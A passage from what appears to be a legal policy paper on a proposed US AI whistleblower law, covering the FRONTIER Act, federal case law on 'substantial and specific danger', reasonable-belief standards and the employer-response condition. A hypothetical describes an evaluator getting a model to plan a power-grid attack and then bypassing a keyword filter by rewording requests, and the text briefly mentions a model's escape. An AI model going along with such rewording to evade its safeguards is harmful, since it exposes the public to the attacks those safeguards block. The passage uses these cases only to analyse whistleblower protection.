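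The amendment could also be politically awkward. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so the Labor Department could be protecting workers who report breaches of a law that the Justice Department is asking a court to strike down.

Even so, federalism isn't a decisive objection. Congress builds some federal law on state law. The Lacey Act, for instance, makes it a federal offense to trade across state lines in wildlife taken in violation of state law. Federal judges also interpret state law routinely, and the amendment would place no duty on the states. Congress could reduce the remaining difficulty by adding only state laws on severe risks from frontier models. That would cover the California, New York and Illinois statutes without making every state rule on chatbots or hiring software a basis for a federal claim.

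### How new federal duties would widen the clause

If the whistleblower bill became law, its federal-law clause would cover any new duty connected with AI that Congress or an agency created. On 16 November 2026, for example, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers, as Lau and colleagues report. A breach of that rule would count as an AI violation without any change to the bill.

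The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9925, could expand the range of AI violations much further. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it grew out of their Great American AI Act draft. It would regulate companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would be "large frontier developers" and would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and "comply with" it. A company that broke its own plan would then be violating federal law, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued.

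The table shows how the FRONTIER Act would change what an employee could report under the federal-law clause.

| What the employee reports | Federal violation under current law? | Under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer skipped a test that its published safety plan requires | Not in itself | Yes |
| A developer knew that someone had stolen a frontier model's weights and did not tell the government | Usually not | Yes, once 72 hours have passed |
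| A developer knowingly misstated a risk assessment in its public report on a new model | Possibly, if the statement misled customers or investors | Yes |
| A developer released a dangerous model in full compliance with its safety plan | Usually not | Usually not, unless the Commerce Secretary had issued an emergency order against the release |

The last row matters because each company would write its own plan. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements by regulation, and breaching them would also count as an AI violation. The very largest developers would also need a licensed outside organization to assess their safety measures and recommend improvements. These developers would have to describe how they had responded or planned to respond, but the section on these assessments doesn't expressly require them to carry out every recommendation. An engineer who reported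 that managers had ignored one might therefore not be reporting a federal violation.

The sponsors split the June draft, which had whistleblower provisions, into separate bills, and Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no whistleblower section. On its own, the FRONTIER Act would create duties without clearly protecting employees who report breaches of them. The whistleblower bill would protect those employees, though most of the FRONTIER Act's duties on large developers would start no earlier than a year after enactment.

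Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents this as a way to avoid a "patchwork of state regulations" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had objected to the June draft's three-year ban on state laws because it would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

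Preemption could help whistleblowers under the bill if it replaced state duties with federal ones. An engineer who reports that her company broke its safety plan under SB 53 is outside the bill's federal-law clause, but the same report would qualify if the duty were federal. She would be worse off only if the federal duty were weaker.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has not become law, and its sponsors may no longer agree on it. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released an outline on 19 November of a new version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, and the full text was still not public ten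 days later. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Like the whistleblower bill, H.R. 9925 will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first.

Trahan's new approach would leave more of the state-law gap in place. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours and a state's were 24, a developer that reported after 48 hours would break only the state's rule. The federal-law clause would still not cover an employee who exposed the delay.

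## What makes a danger "substantial and specific"?

Few warnings about frontier models describe a breach of federal law, so most would have to qualify under the bill's danger clause, which covers only a "substantial and specific danger". The phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees. Judges applying that law consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be. Their decisions would help an AI worker recognize a very strong or a hopeless case. But most of those decisions concern physical hazards in government work, and officials have disagreed sharply about less clear cases.

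### The reactor engineer and the general critic

The *Civil Service Reform Act of 1978* forbade federal managers to punish an employee for disclosing information that she reasonably believed was evidence of certain problems, including violations of law, mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The list is now in section 2302(b)(8) of title 5 of the U.S. Code.

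The Senate committee that wrote the bill explained the phrase with two examples in its report (No. 95-969). Whitaker and Schmerling quote both in *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (1998). An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate would be protected, but an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complained that the agency was not doing enough to protect the environment would not.

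The first employee may well be describing the larger problem, but her complaint identifies nothing an investigator could inspect. The engineer has named a piece of equipment that could fail, and anyone who knows reactors can work out what would happen if it did. The committee did not require the engineer to show that a meltdown was probable.

Congress passed the *Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989* because it thought tribunals had read the earlier law too narrowly. According to Whitaker and Schmerling, Congress replaced "a disclosure" with "any disclosure" to stop judges from inventing exceptions, and "as a reprisal for" with "because of" so that employees would no longer have to prove a manager's motive. The AI bill also uses "because of". Congress narrowed one category in 1989, from mismanagement to "gross" mismanagement, but it kept the wording on dangers.

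### The test in *Chambers*

In the leading case, Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told *The Washington Post* in late 2003 that she had too few officers to keep the public safe. The Interior Department removed her in July 2004. She appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, and the Board ruled that she had only disagreed with a budget policy on which reasonable people could differ.

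The Federal Circuit rejected that reasoning in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). The Board had used the test for gross mismanagement, but the court held that dangers need a separate test, since a lawful and defensible budget can still put people at risk. Under the current U.S. Code, which takes the same approach, a complaint about a lawful policy decision counts as a "disclosure" only if the employee reasonably believes that it reveals a listed problem, such as a substantial and specific danger. If courts applied this approach to the AI bill, a company could not defeat a report merely by calling a model's release date a business judgment.

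The court then named three factors:

- **Likelihood.** A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify.
- **Timing.** Harm in the immediate or near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
- **Consequences.** The judge considers what would happen if the danger became real.

According to the court, likelihood and timing determine whether a danger is specific, and the consequences determine whether it is substantial. This gives "specific" a wider meaning than it has in ordinary English. A worker could describe a hazard in detail and still not show that it is specific, if the harm is too unlikely or too far off.

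The court did not explain how to weigh one factor against another. Suppose an engineer thinks a fault has a 1 percent chance of killing thousands of people. The expected loss is greater than that from a near-certain minor accident, so a risk analyst would probably rank the fault as the greater danger. A judge might not, because the danger must be both substantial and specific, and enormous consequences only help show that it is substantial. But the court called these factors a guide, and its opinion sets no minimum probability. A judge could decide that a 1 percent chance is not "speculative" if the engineer can explain where the number comes from.

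### Two statements, two results

The Board rejected Chambers's claim a second time, and she appealed again. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit examined her statements sentence by sentence.

Chambers had told the reporter that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that the law protected this statement because traffic accidents are a serious danger, she had identified both the cause and the result, and the harm had already happened. Her belief was also reasonable. The test is whether a disinterested observer, knowing what the employee knew or could easily find out, could reach the same conclusion. Chambers was an expert in public safety, and her own supervisor acknowledged that police staffing could affect road safety.

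Chambers had also told the reporter that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year. The court held that the law did not protect this statement. Chambers conceded that the figure alone revealed no danger, but argued that it was part of a larger warning that too little money meant too few officers, which increased the danger. The court disagreed because she had not alleged any particular danger in connection with the figure.

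A whistleblower can therefore be protected for only part of what she discloses. For example, if an AI engineer reported a hazard to a senator and included her employer's confidential revenue forecast to explain why managers were in a hurry, the company might still be able to discipline her for disclosing the forecast.

The court did not rule on Chambers's vaguer remark that there were no longer enough officers to protect the city's green spaces. The two Board members had disagreed about whether the law protected it. The case ended in January 2011, when the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered the Department of the Interior to reinstate her, six and a half years after her removal (*Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, 2011).

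### Other warnings that passed or failed

In its 2010 opinion, the Federal Circuit reviewed earlier decisions and found that successful employees had shown either past harm or detailed circumstances that made harm likely soon. In one case, the Board protected a 1990s report by Wojcicki, an Air Force employee, that sandblasting had made him cough up blood and was exposing his colleagues to similar hazards.

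Braga's case is more useful to anyone who wants to warn of a danger before it injures someone. He designed body armor for the Army and reported that real anti-personnel mines were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design for. Soldiers who relied on the armor could be killed or maimed. The Board protected this warning too. Braga could compare a written specification with a known weapon and identify the people who would be hurt.

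Two other cases show how little an employee needs to get a hearing. Johnston worked for an agency that transported nuclear weapons, and objected to a plan to put people without the right training in charge of safety. Woodworth reported that workers who took missiles apart were breathing in toxic residue. Both gave enough detail for the Board to hear their claims. Neither ruling decided whether the employee would win, so lawyers who cite these rulings as victories are overstating them.

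The Merit Systems Protection Board has also treated "substantial" and "specific" as separate questions. A hospital employee complained of numerous security deficiencies and linked them to at least two incidents in which patients had threatened medical staff with serious injury. An administrative judge found the warning specific but did not consider whether the danger was substantial. The Board held that it was, because the prospect of bodily injury to staff was serious enough. The Board also describes a case, brought by a firefighter who had lost his smoke-jumping duties, in which an administrative judge found that a warning about arsenic in well water was protected. The judge found that the warning reasonably asserted either a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger, so the decision is weaker evidence of what the danger test alone requires.

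Prescott's 1981 case, about a government institute's decision to stop research into child abuse and neglect, failed. According to Whitaker and Schmerling, the Board held that ending the research did not show a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The research might eventually have saved children, but only if it had produced useful findings and officials had acted on them. The link between stopping it and any harm is therefore much less direct than the link between a weak armor plate and a wounded soldier.

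The Federal Circuit also quoted an earlier Board ruling that the law does not protect a warning about a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" if the warning fails to identify who or what is at risk. It cited its own 1999 decision in *Herman v. Department of Justice* for the rule that a danger "only potentially arising in the future" does not qualify. Taken literally, that rule would exclude Braga, since every warning concerns the future to some extent. The three factors explain the cases better than the rule does.

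These decisions also affect how the word "public" is interpreted. Several of the successful warnings concerned hazards to a fairly small group of workers rather than the general population. But those workers were government employees, so a private AI company might argue that a hazard confined to its own laboratory endangers its staff but not the public.

### What the air marshal's case decided

The best-known dispute involving the phrase did not settle what it means. In July 2003, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) warned its air marshals about a possible hijacking plot. Soon afterwards, it cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas to save money on hotels. Robert MacLean, a marshal, thought this was dangerous and told a reporter. The TSA reversed the decision after an outcry in Congress, and fired MacLean in 2006 when it learned he was the source.

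The 1978 law does not protect public disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law". The government argued that this exception covered MacLean's disclosure because TSA regulations prohibited it. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court disagreed, 7–2. It reasoned that Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same section, so "law" alone did not include an agency's regulations. The government also relied on a statute that required the TSA to make such regulations, but the Court held that the statute did not itself prohibit the disclosure.

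The Supreme Court did not decide whether cancelling the missions had created a substantial and specific danger, or whether MacLean reasonably believed that it had. The appeals court had left those questions to the Board. *MacLean* therefore does not establish that the phrase covers security risks.

The decision is still relevant to the AI bill because the bill treats secrecy differently. It has no exception for disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", and instead protects only a "lawful act". The Supreme Court's argument depended on the contrast between "law" and "law, rule, or regulation", and section 3 of the bill contains no such contrast. If an engineer sent a state regulator a document that a federal agency's secrecy rules barred her from sharing, her employer could argue that breaking a regulation is unlawful, and she could not use *MacLean* to rebut that directly. Unless a court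 interpreted "lawful" generously, she could have less protection than MacLean had.

### Private workers who already have this protection

Congress has already used the phrase in laws that protect some private employees. Under section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code, a federal contractor may not punish an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 4701 of title 10 does the same for contractors of the Defense Department and NASA. Both laws also cover subcontractors and organizations that receive federal grants. Gitau and colleagues cite section 4712 as a model for protecting outside testers of AI models, but the law may also protect some employees of AI developers.

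Under either law, the danger apparently need not relate to the government contract. Section 4712 requires mismanagement to be "of a Federal contract or grant", and a violation of law must be "related to" one. The words about danger have no such limit, and in section 4701 they are in a separate subparagraph, which makes it harder to argue that a limit from a neighboring phrase applies to them. An engineer who worked only on a consumer chatbot could therefore report a danger from that chatbot, as long as her employer was a federal contractor. The text favors this reading, though an employer would answer that Congress was regulating procurement and can't have meant to cover a company's entire business because it sold one product to one agency.

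It can be harder to establish whether her employer is a contractor. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department announced awards of up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's award went to a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, and many of the company's engineers presumably work for a different legal entity. They could argue that this entity supplies the models and is therefore a subcontractor. The award was also an "other transaction agreement", which lets the department pay for prototypes without an ordinary procurement contract. A company could argue that such an agreement doesn't make it a "contractor". Neither difficulty would arise if the legal entity that employs her held an ordinary federal contract or grant.

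The contractor laws also do not protect a disclosure that relates to an intelligence agency's activities, or that concerns something an employee discovered while doing contract work for such an agency. That would exclude some of the people best placed to see how intelligence agencies and the military use AI.

So it is too broad to say that federal law protects only government employees who warn of danger. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who warns of a model's escape. She could argue that the contractor laws protect her if she could show that OpenAI is a contractor and that the danger was to public health or safety. Under the bill, she would not have to show that OpenAI is a contractor, but the table shows that the bill would not be better for her in every respect.

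| | Federal contractor laws | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients | Any employer in commerce |
| Subject of the danger | Public health or safety | Public health, public safety or national security |
| Must the danger come from AI? | No | Yes |
| Must someone have failed to respond appropriately? | No | Yes |
| First official to investigate | The agency's inspector general | The Labor Department |

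New York's labor law goes further than the contractor laws. Since January 2022, it has protected private employees who report an employer practice that they reasonably believe "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the employer does no government business. An engineer in a New York office may therefore have a claim today that a colleague doing the same work in another state does not.

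### "National security"

The 1978 law treated national security as a reason to withhold protection. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Whistleblowers* explains that Congress excluded employees of intelligence agencies and, in 1989, kept the exemption for information that an executive order requires to be secret. The AI bill would instead let workers report dangers to national security.

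The addition matters most when a danger might not injure anyone directly. A model that helped a foreign government read American diplomats' messages would threaten national security, but not obviously public health or safety. The addition might also cover thefts that fall outside the bill's security definition, such as the theft of research methods with military uses.

The bill doesn't define "national security", and the cases on health and safety offer little help. In *Cole v. Young* (1956), the Supreme Court interpreted the term in a law that the government had used to dismiss a food and drug inspector. The Court held that it covered only activities directly concerned with the nation's safety, not its general welfare. An AI company could cite *Cole* against a worker who warned that her employer's carelessness was helping Chinese competitors catch up. She would need to explain what a foreign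 military or intelligence service could do as a result, not just that an American company would lose its lead.

Proving such a danger would also be difficult. Chambers could count accidents, and Braga could look up how powerful a mine was, but an AI engineer seldom knows what a hostile government can already do without her company's model. The officials who do know may not be free to tell her. The reasonable-belief rule should help, since it is based on the facts she knew or could readily find out. But under that rule, a worker with less access to information may have less to support her belief, even when the danger is real.

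### A danger that AI "may pose"

The 1978 law requires information that "evidences" a danger, while the AI bill refers to a danger that the development, deployment or use of AI "may pose". A worker's lawyer would argue that "may" lowers the required likelihood. A danger is already a possibility of harm, so "may" would add nothing if the worker still had to show that the danger certainly existed. The lawyer would also point out that Congress could have written "poses", as New York's legislature did.

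The employer would reply that people often write "any danger it may pose" when they mean "whatever danger it poses". On this reading "may" doesn't change the test, because the danger must still be substantial and specific. When the bill's drafters wanted a very low threshold, they wrote "could potentially allow", as they did in the definition of "AI security vulnerability".

The most plausible reading lies between these two. "May" should help a worker who can describe a serious and fairly immediate harm but can't prove that the model would cause it. For example, she might have test results showing that a model sometimes gives correct instructions for disabling a hospital's backup power, but not know whether an attacker would succeed with them. The word would help less if she predicted harm from models that nobody has built, because allowing for uncertainty wouldn't make that danger less distant.

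### How predictable is the phrase?

Supporters of the bill treat the phrase as well understood. Gitau and colleagues write that it has "three decades of interpretive case law behind it", and Sayidali and colleagues write that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. The second claim is right. Traffic accidents on one road met the standard in Chambers, and so did fumes in one workshop in Wojcicki.

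Decades of use have not made the phrase easy to apply. Congress enacted it in 1978, and in 2006 the Board was still applying the wrong test to it. That year, a Board majority found Chambers's sentence about the parkway unprotected, over one member's dissent. The next two members to consider the sentence disagreed with each other, and the appeals court finally sided with Chambers. An engineer deciding whether to write to a senator can't expect to judge the question better than these specialists, who decided such cases for a living.

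Whistleblower claims in general also fared poorly in the early years. Whitaker and Schmerling report that fewer than 20 percent of employees who brought cases to the Board between 1989 and 1993 succeeded, and that the Federal Circuit ruled for employees on the merits of a whistleblower defense only twice between 1982 and 1993. These figures are old and cover every kind of disclosure, so they don't measure how hard the danger test is to meet. But they show that employees may seldom win even when a statute's wording favors them.

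The AI cases would also have different decision-makers, and the Board's decisions would not bind the federal district courts. S. 1792 would entitle either side to a jury trial in those courts. Board members and appeals judges explain their conclusions in writing, so later employees can compare their own facts with those of earlier cases. Juries usually return verdicts without reasons, so even a long series of AI cases might give the next worker little guidance.

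Still, judges would probably start with the *Chambers* factors, because they generally presume that when Congress copies a phrase with an established meaning, it intends to keep that meaning. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate. In reaching that decision, the Court traced the Act's "contributing factor" standard back to the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. The AI bill adopts the same standard by referring to the aviation whistleblower law, so the answer to whether an employee must prove intent is fairly predictable.

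The borrowed contributing-factor standard sets out what an employee must prove about the employer's decision, but the borrowed "substantial and specific" test requires a court to judge how likely the harm is, when it might occur and how severe it would be. Past decisions about asbestos or armor don't supply those numbers for a new technology. A court could also depart from the old decisions because the setting is different. Federal employees report on a government that answers to the public, while a private company has trade secrets and competitors, and might persuade a judge to require firmer evidence before its staff take a warning outside. A worker could reply that the public has even fewer ways to find out about hazards inside a private company.

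The case law is most useful as advice on how to write a report. An engineer should name the model and the fault, attach the test result, identify who could be hurt, and explain why it could happen soon. Congress could make this advice more dependable by writing the three factors into the bill and stating whether a very grave danger can qualify even if its probability is low.

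## What must an employee believe about the employer's response?

The danger clause covers "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, so an engineer's report has to describe that failure, not just the danger. This condition matters because a company often first learns of a danger from the employee's warning and has not yet had time to respond.

### What the summaries leave out

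Many descriptions of the bill omit the condition. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, a briefing by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, lists the subjects a worker could report as security flaws, legal violations and "dangerous practices". Sayidali and colleagues also omit the condition, although all three signed a July 2026 paper that criticized it.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* mentions the failure to respond but omits "appropriately", which makes the clause look weaker than it is. If the bill covered only a failure to respond, a company could answer a warning about a dangerous model with a one-line email and say that it had responded. Because the clause includes "appropriately", the worker can argue that the email was inadequate.

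OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* calls the bill's definitions very broad, even though it quotes the condition. That description fits the federal-law clause, but the danger clause is narrower than the law it borrows from, which protects federal employees who report a danger regardless of what the employer did about it. A month before the bill was introduced, the Institute for Law and AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on whistleblower policy, suggested that California use the federal employees' formula.

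### The case against the condition

In their July paper, Gitau and colleagues at AIWI and CARMA recommend deleting the words. They call the wording unprecedented in federal whistleblowing law and suggest that it may have been "a benign drafting choice". Their main complaint is that a whistleblower would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the employer's response was inadequate.

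The bill also doesn't define an appropriate response. Gitau and colleagues expect courts to take years to settle the question, and until then lawyers couldn't confidently tell clients whether a report would qualify. They warn that an employer could point to any response, "however cosmetic or insufficient", and argue that the worker had no protection.

Federal law already makes some protection depend on how the employer responded to a hazard. Under the Surface Transportation Assistance Act, a truck driver who refuses to drive because she reasonably fears serious injury is protected only if she asked her employer to correct the hazard and could not get it fixed. But that rule covers refusing to work, which leaves the employer with a missed delivery, while the AI bill would apply a similar condition to reporting. The railroad safety law, by contrast, protects workers who report a hazardous condition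 whether or not the railroad has dealt with it.

An employee does have to address both the danger and the employer's response, but this double burden is lighter than Gitau and colleagues suggest. Section 3(a) of the bill protects information about an AI violation and also about "any conduct that the covered individual reasonably believes constitutes" one. A worker who relies on the quoted phrase must show that she reasonably believed that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, but she need not prove that either belief was correct.

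### What makes a belief reasonable

The bill's reasonable-belief wording closely follows the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report conduct they reasonably believe constitutes certain kinds of fraud. Decisions under that law are therefore the best guide to how courts would read the AI bill. Under those decisions, reasonable belief has a subjective part and an objective part, and the employee must satisfy both.

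The subjective part requires the employee to have actually believed what she reported. An engineer who told colleagues in private messages that a new safeguard worked well, and then told a senator that it was useless, would probably fail this part. The employee does not need to have been certain. In *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009), two in-house lawyers raised suspicions of fraud connected with a merger. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects a reasonable but mistaken belief, and that employees need not prove fraud before suggesting an investigation.

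For the objective part, a court asks whether a reasonable person with the same training and experience, knowing the same facts, could have held the same belief. In *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011), the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board applied this two-part test to employees who had reported falsified data in clinical trials. Expertise can count against a worker, as in *Allen v. Administrative Review Board* (2008), where the Fifth Circuit judged an accountant's belief by what an accountant should have known. A court might likewise expect an AI security specialist, but not a recruiter, to notice that a second safeguard made the first one's weakness harmless.

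The law for federal employees reaches much the same result through the "disinterested observer" test, which the Federal Circuit used in the Chambers case. The test comes from *Lachance v. White* (1999), in which an Air Force education official had criticized a new program. The court held that an employee's own belief is not enough, even if colleagues share it. A petition signed by forty engineers would therefore not by itself make their belief reasonable, although the facts that persuaded them might.

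A worker can also be right about a danger and lose because she reported the wrong kind of problem. In *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology* (2014), a manager said that his employer had let a colleague mark fire-safety designs as approved without proper review. The Second Circuit ruled against him because he could not reasonably have believed that this was shareholder fraud, the kind of problem the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covered. An AI engineer could make the same mistake by reporting a frightening test result but not the company's response to it. A judge might not excuse her because she had read in a summary of the Act that the danger alone was enough, though several summaries say so.

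### Why good faith is not enough

The CITP Blog writes that whistleblowers need only "act in good faith in flagging a possible violation". The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that has endorsed the bill, writes that they need not prove the violation if they believe in good faith that one could result. The bill does not require proof, as both say, but good faith usually means honesty, and an honest belief can be unreasonable. An employee convinced that a chatbot was planning an attack, with no evidence except its odd tone, would be acting in good faith but would probably have no protection.

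The AI bill's sponsors chose the words "reasonably believes" instead of "in good faith", the standard Congress used in the railroad safety law to protect workers who report hazardous conditions.

A worker could also misread "good faith" as requiring pure motives. Since 2012, the law for federal employees has stated that a disclosure does not lose protection because of the employee's motive. The AI bill has no such sentence, but its test concerns what the worker believed, not why she spoke. An engineer who was angry about a missed promotion could still qualify if the facts supported her report.

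### Monday: the first warning

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model on Monday and finds that ordinary users could get it to plan an attack on a power grid. The company intends to release the model in ten days. Assume this is a substantial and specific danger. She tells her manager that afternoon, and he fires her on Tuesday for telling him.

Suppose an employee warns her company about a danger and is fired for it. The bill forbids retaliation for providing information about an AI violation, but when she gives the warning, the company has not yet failed to respond to the danger. Firing her is a bad response, but it comes after the warning. Read literally, the danger clause would not protect an employee who gives the company its earliest chance to fix the problem.

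The evaluator's lawyer could argue that she reasonably believed a failure was coming. In *Sylvester*, the Board held that an employee may report a violation that is about to happen if she reasonably believes it is likely. If the manager had said the week before that nothing would move the release date, the evaluator would have some basis for that belief. The Fourth Circuit was stricter in *Livingston v. Wyeth* (2008), a Sarbanes-Oxley case about a vaccine plant, and required the employee to believe that a violation already existed. The AI bill uses the word the Fourth Circuit interpreted, "constitutes", so the evaluator might win at the Labor Department and lose in court.

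She would have a better case if managers had already known. Section 3(a) protects information "regarding" an actual AI violation as well as one the worker reasonably believes exists. If emails disclosed in the lawsuit showed that another team had reported the same result in the spring and that executives had done nothing, a failure already existed on Monday, even though she didn't know about it. Her test result would arguably be information regarding that failure. Her protection would then depend on luck, because she could not have known on Monday that the emails would support her case.

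The purpose of the bill also favors her. Section 3 expressly protects reports to supervisors, and it would be odd for Congress to encourage employees to raise dangers internally but leave the first such report unprotected. The employer would answer that the bill protects internal reports of lawbreaking and security lapses from the start, so the provision would still cover many reports even if it excluded hers. It would add that the same provision refers to people with authority to investigate or end "the misconduct", which suggests that someone has already done wrong. The employer has the stronger argument on the text alone.

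### Wednesday: the weak safeguard

If the manager doesn't fire her and the company adds a filter on Wednesday that blocks requests containing certain words, the company can say that it acted within two days. Gitau and colleagues fear this response for that reason.

The filter is of limited help to the company because, by adding it, managers showed that they thought there was a danger to respond to. That makes it harder for them to dismiss the evaluator's finding as speculation. Whether the response was appropriate is still in dispute, and depends heavily on the release date. A crude filter might be a sensible first step if the release were six months away, but with eight days left and no other work planned, it looks more like the whole response.

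The company's own rules could help settle the matter. If its safety policy commits it to postponing a release after such a test result, an engineer can reasonably believe that a word filter is not an appropriate response. The CITP Blog proposes expanding the definition of "AI violation" to cover any failure to follow internal safety protocols, and mentions reports that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. Without that change, a broken protocol would be evidence of a failure but would not establish one by itself.

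On Thursday the evaluator gets past the filter by rewording her requests, and she tells her manager. Unlike her first warning, this second one plainly concerns an inadequate response. The bill would probably protect it, and would protect it better than the first.

### Friday: the letter to a regulator

By Friday the evaluator has a test result, a failed safeguard and a manager who knows about both. If she reports all three to a regulator, she has a good claim that she reasonably believed the company failed to respond appropriately. Bullock and Arnold imagine a similar case: a company under competitive pressure releases a model with safeguards that its employees think users can easily get around. The employee in their example reports the safety test results. She would be wise to report the weakness of the safeguards too, because the test results alone show the danger but not the company's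 inadequate response.

What the company told her beforehand could weaken the claim. In *Day v. Staples* (2009), the First Circuit treated an employer's explanations to an employee as relevant to whether his belief was reasonable. If the manager had shown the evaluator a plan for a stronger safeguard and promised not to release the model without it, she would struggle to call the response a failure on Friday. Her belief would be much easier to defend if he had told her that the filter was final or had not answered her at all.

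An employee may not know what the company is doing about a danger she has seen. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that employees can detect the risks of AI much better than outsiders can, but this is truer of the danger itself than of the company's response. An evaluator sees the test results, but executives may decide what to do about them in meetings she doesn't attend. A court would judge her by what she knew and could readily have found out, so before she sends the letter, she should ask in writing what the company intends to do.

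When the company decided to fire her also matters. If it fired her on Friday evening but could prove that it had decided to on Tuesday because of her first warning, her letter could not have contributed to the decision. She would then have to argue that her first warning, on Monday, was itself protected.

### Whose failure counts

The danger clause refers only to "any failure" and does not specify who must have failed to respond, although Legal 500 describes it as covering "an AI company's failure" and Bullock and Arnold also refer to a company's failure. An employee could therefore argue that the clause applies when her manager ignored her report, even if the chief executive would have acted on it. She could also report a hospital that kept using a diagnostic model after learning that it missed strokes, even though her employer had only supplied the software.

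The text doesn't exclude a government agency that ignored a warning, so a worker could report the agency's inaction to Congress. A court might resist the broadest readings because section 3(a)(3) refers to "the misconduct", a term that fits a negligent company better than a slow regulator. But the word "any" is broad, and the definition's other clause, on breaches of federal law, doesn't name an offender either.

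It is also unclear whether a company can fail to respond to a danger it doesn't know about. In ordinary speech, responding to something implies having noticed it. If courts adopted that meaning, a company that never tested its models would not have failed to respond to dangers that testing would have revealed. An employee who complained about the lack of testing would then have a weaker claim than one whose company tested but did too little about the results. A court could avoid this by treating a decision not to look for an obvious hazard as a failure to respond to it.

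### Is there a good reason to keep the words?

Supporters of the bill do not appear to have published a defense of the response condition. The best argument for it is probably that companies need some time to fix what their staff discover. Developers hire evaluators to find dangerous behavior before release, so alarming results are a normal part of the job. If employees could immediately report each one to any member of Congress, a company might run fewer tests or restrict who could see the results. The condition also gives the employer a reason to respond well, since a good response makes a later complaint to a regulator harder to justify.

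Confidentiality is a weaker reason for the response condition. Bullock and Arnold accept that a law could be so broad that employees might give technical secrets to competitors, but they think the bill addresses this by protecting only reports about serious dangers that are made internally or to officials. Both limits would apply without the response condition.

A larger problem with the argument about giving companies time is that the condition also applies to internal reports. Monday's warning gives managers more time than any later report to act before outsiders hear of the danger, which is what a company should want, yet it has the least protection.

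The table shows what deleting the condition would change, assuming that the evaluator has described a substantial and specific danger.

| The evaluator's report | With the response condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's first warning to her manager | Doubtful, unless someone had already failed to respond or seemed about to | Protected |
| Friday's letter, after she got past the filter | Probably protected | Protected |
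| A letter sent while she knows that the company has postponed the release and is building a proper safeguard | Probably not protected | Possibly protected, though the delay makes the danger less immediate |

Only the last row supports keeping the words, and even there the danger test would partly serve the same purpose, because postponing a release makes harm less likely and more distant.

Congress could give companies time more directly. New York generally expects a private employee to make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor before she goes to a public body. It waives this when the danger is imminent and serious, or when she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem. Under a rule like that, the worker knows what to do, and her first internal warning is still protected.

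Gitau and colleagues propose something similar for disclosures to the press and the public, which the bill does not protect. A worker could go public if she had already reported the matter and "no adequate action" had followed within a reasonable period, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if reporting it through the usual channels would be futile or lead to retaliation. "Adequate" is no clearer than "appropriately", so their proposal would produce some of the uncertainty they object to. But that uncertainty would affect only public disclosures, because the bill would already protect her for telling her manager and the government.

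## Do the definitions reach catastrophic risks that no law forbids?

The bill would protect some warnings about catastrophic risks that no law forbids. The worker would usually have to connect the risk to an existing AI system and to someone's failure to address it. A forecast about systems that nobody has built would probably not be protected, even if the predicted harm were catastrophic.

The table applies the definitions to five reports. A worker needs to satisfy only one of the three columns.

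| What the worker reports | Security definition | Federal-law clause | Danger clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company released a model that can plan damaging cyberattacks, gave it weak safeguards and misdescribed the test results | Likely not | Doubtful | Likely covered |
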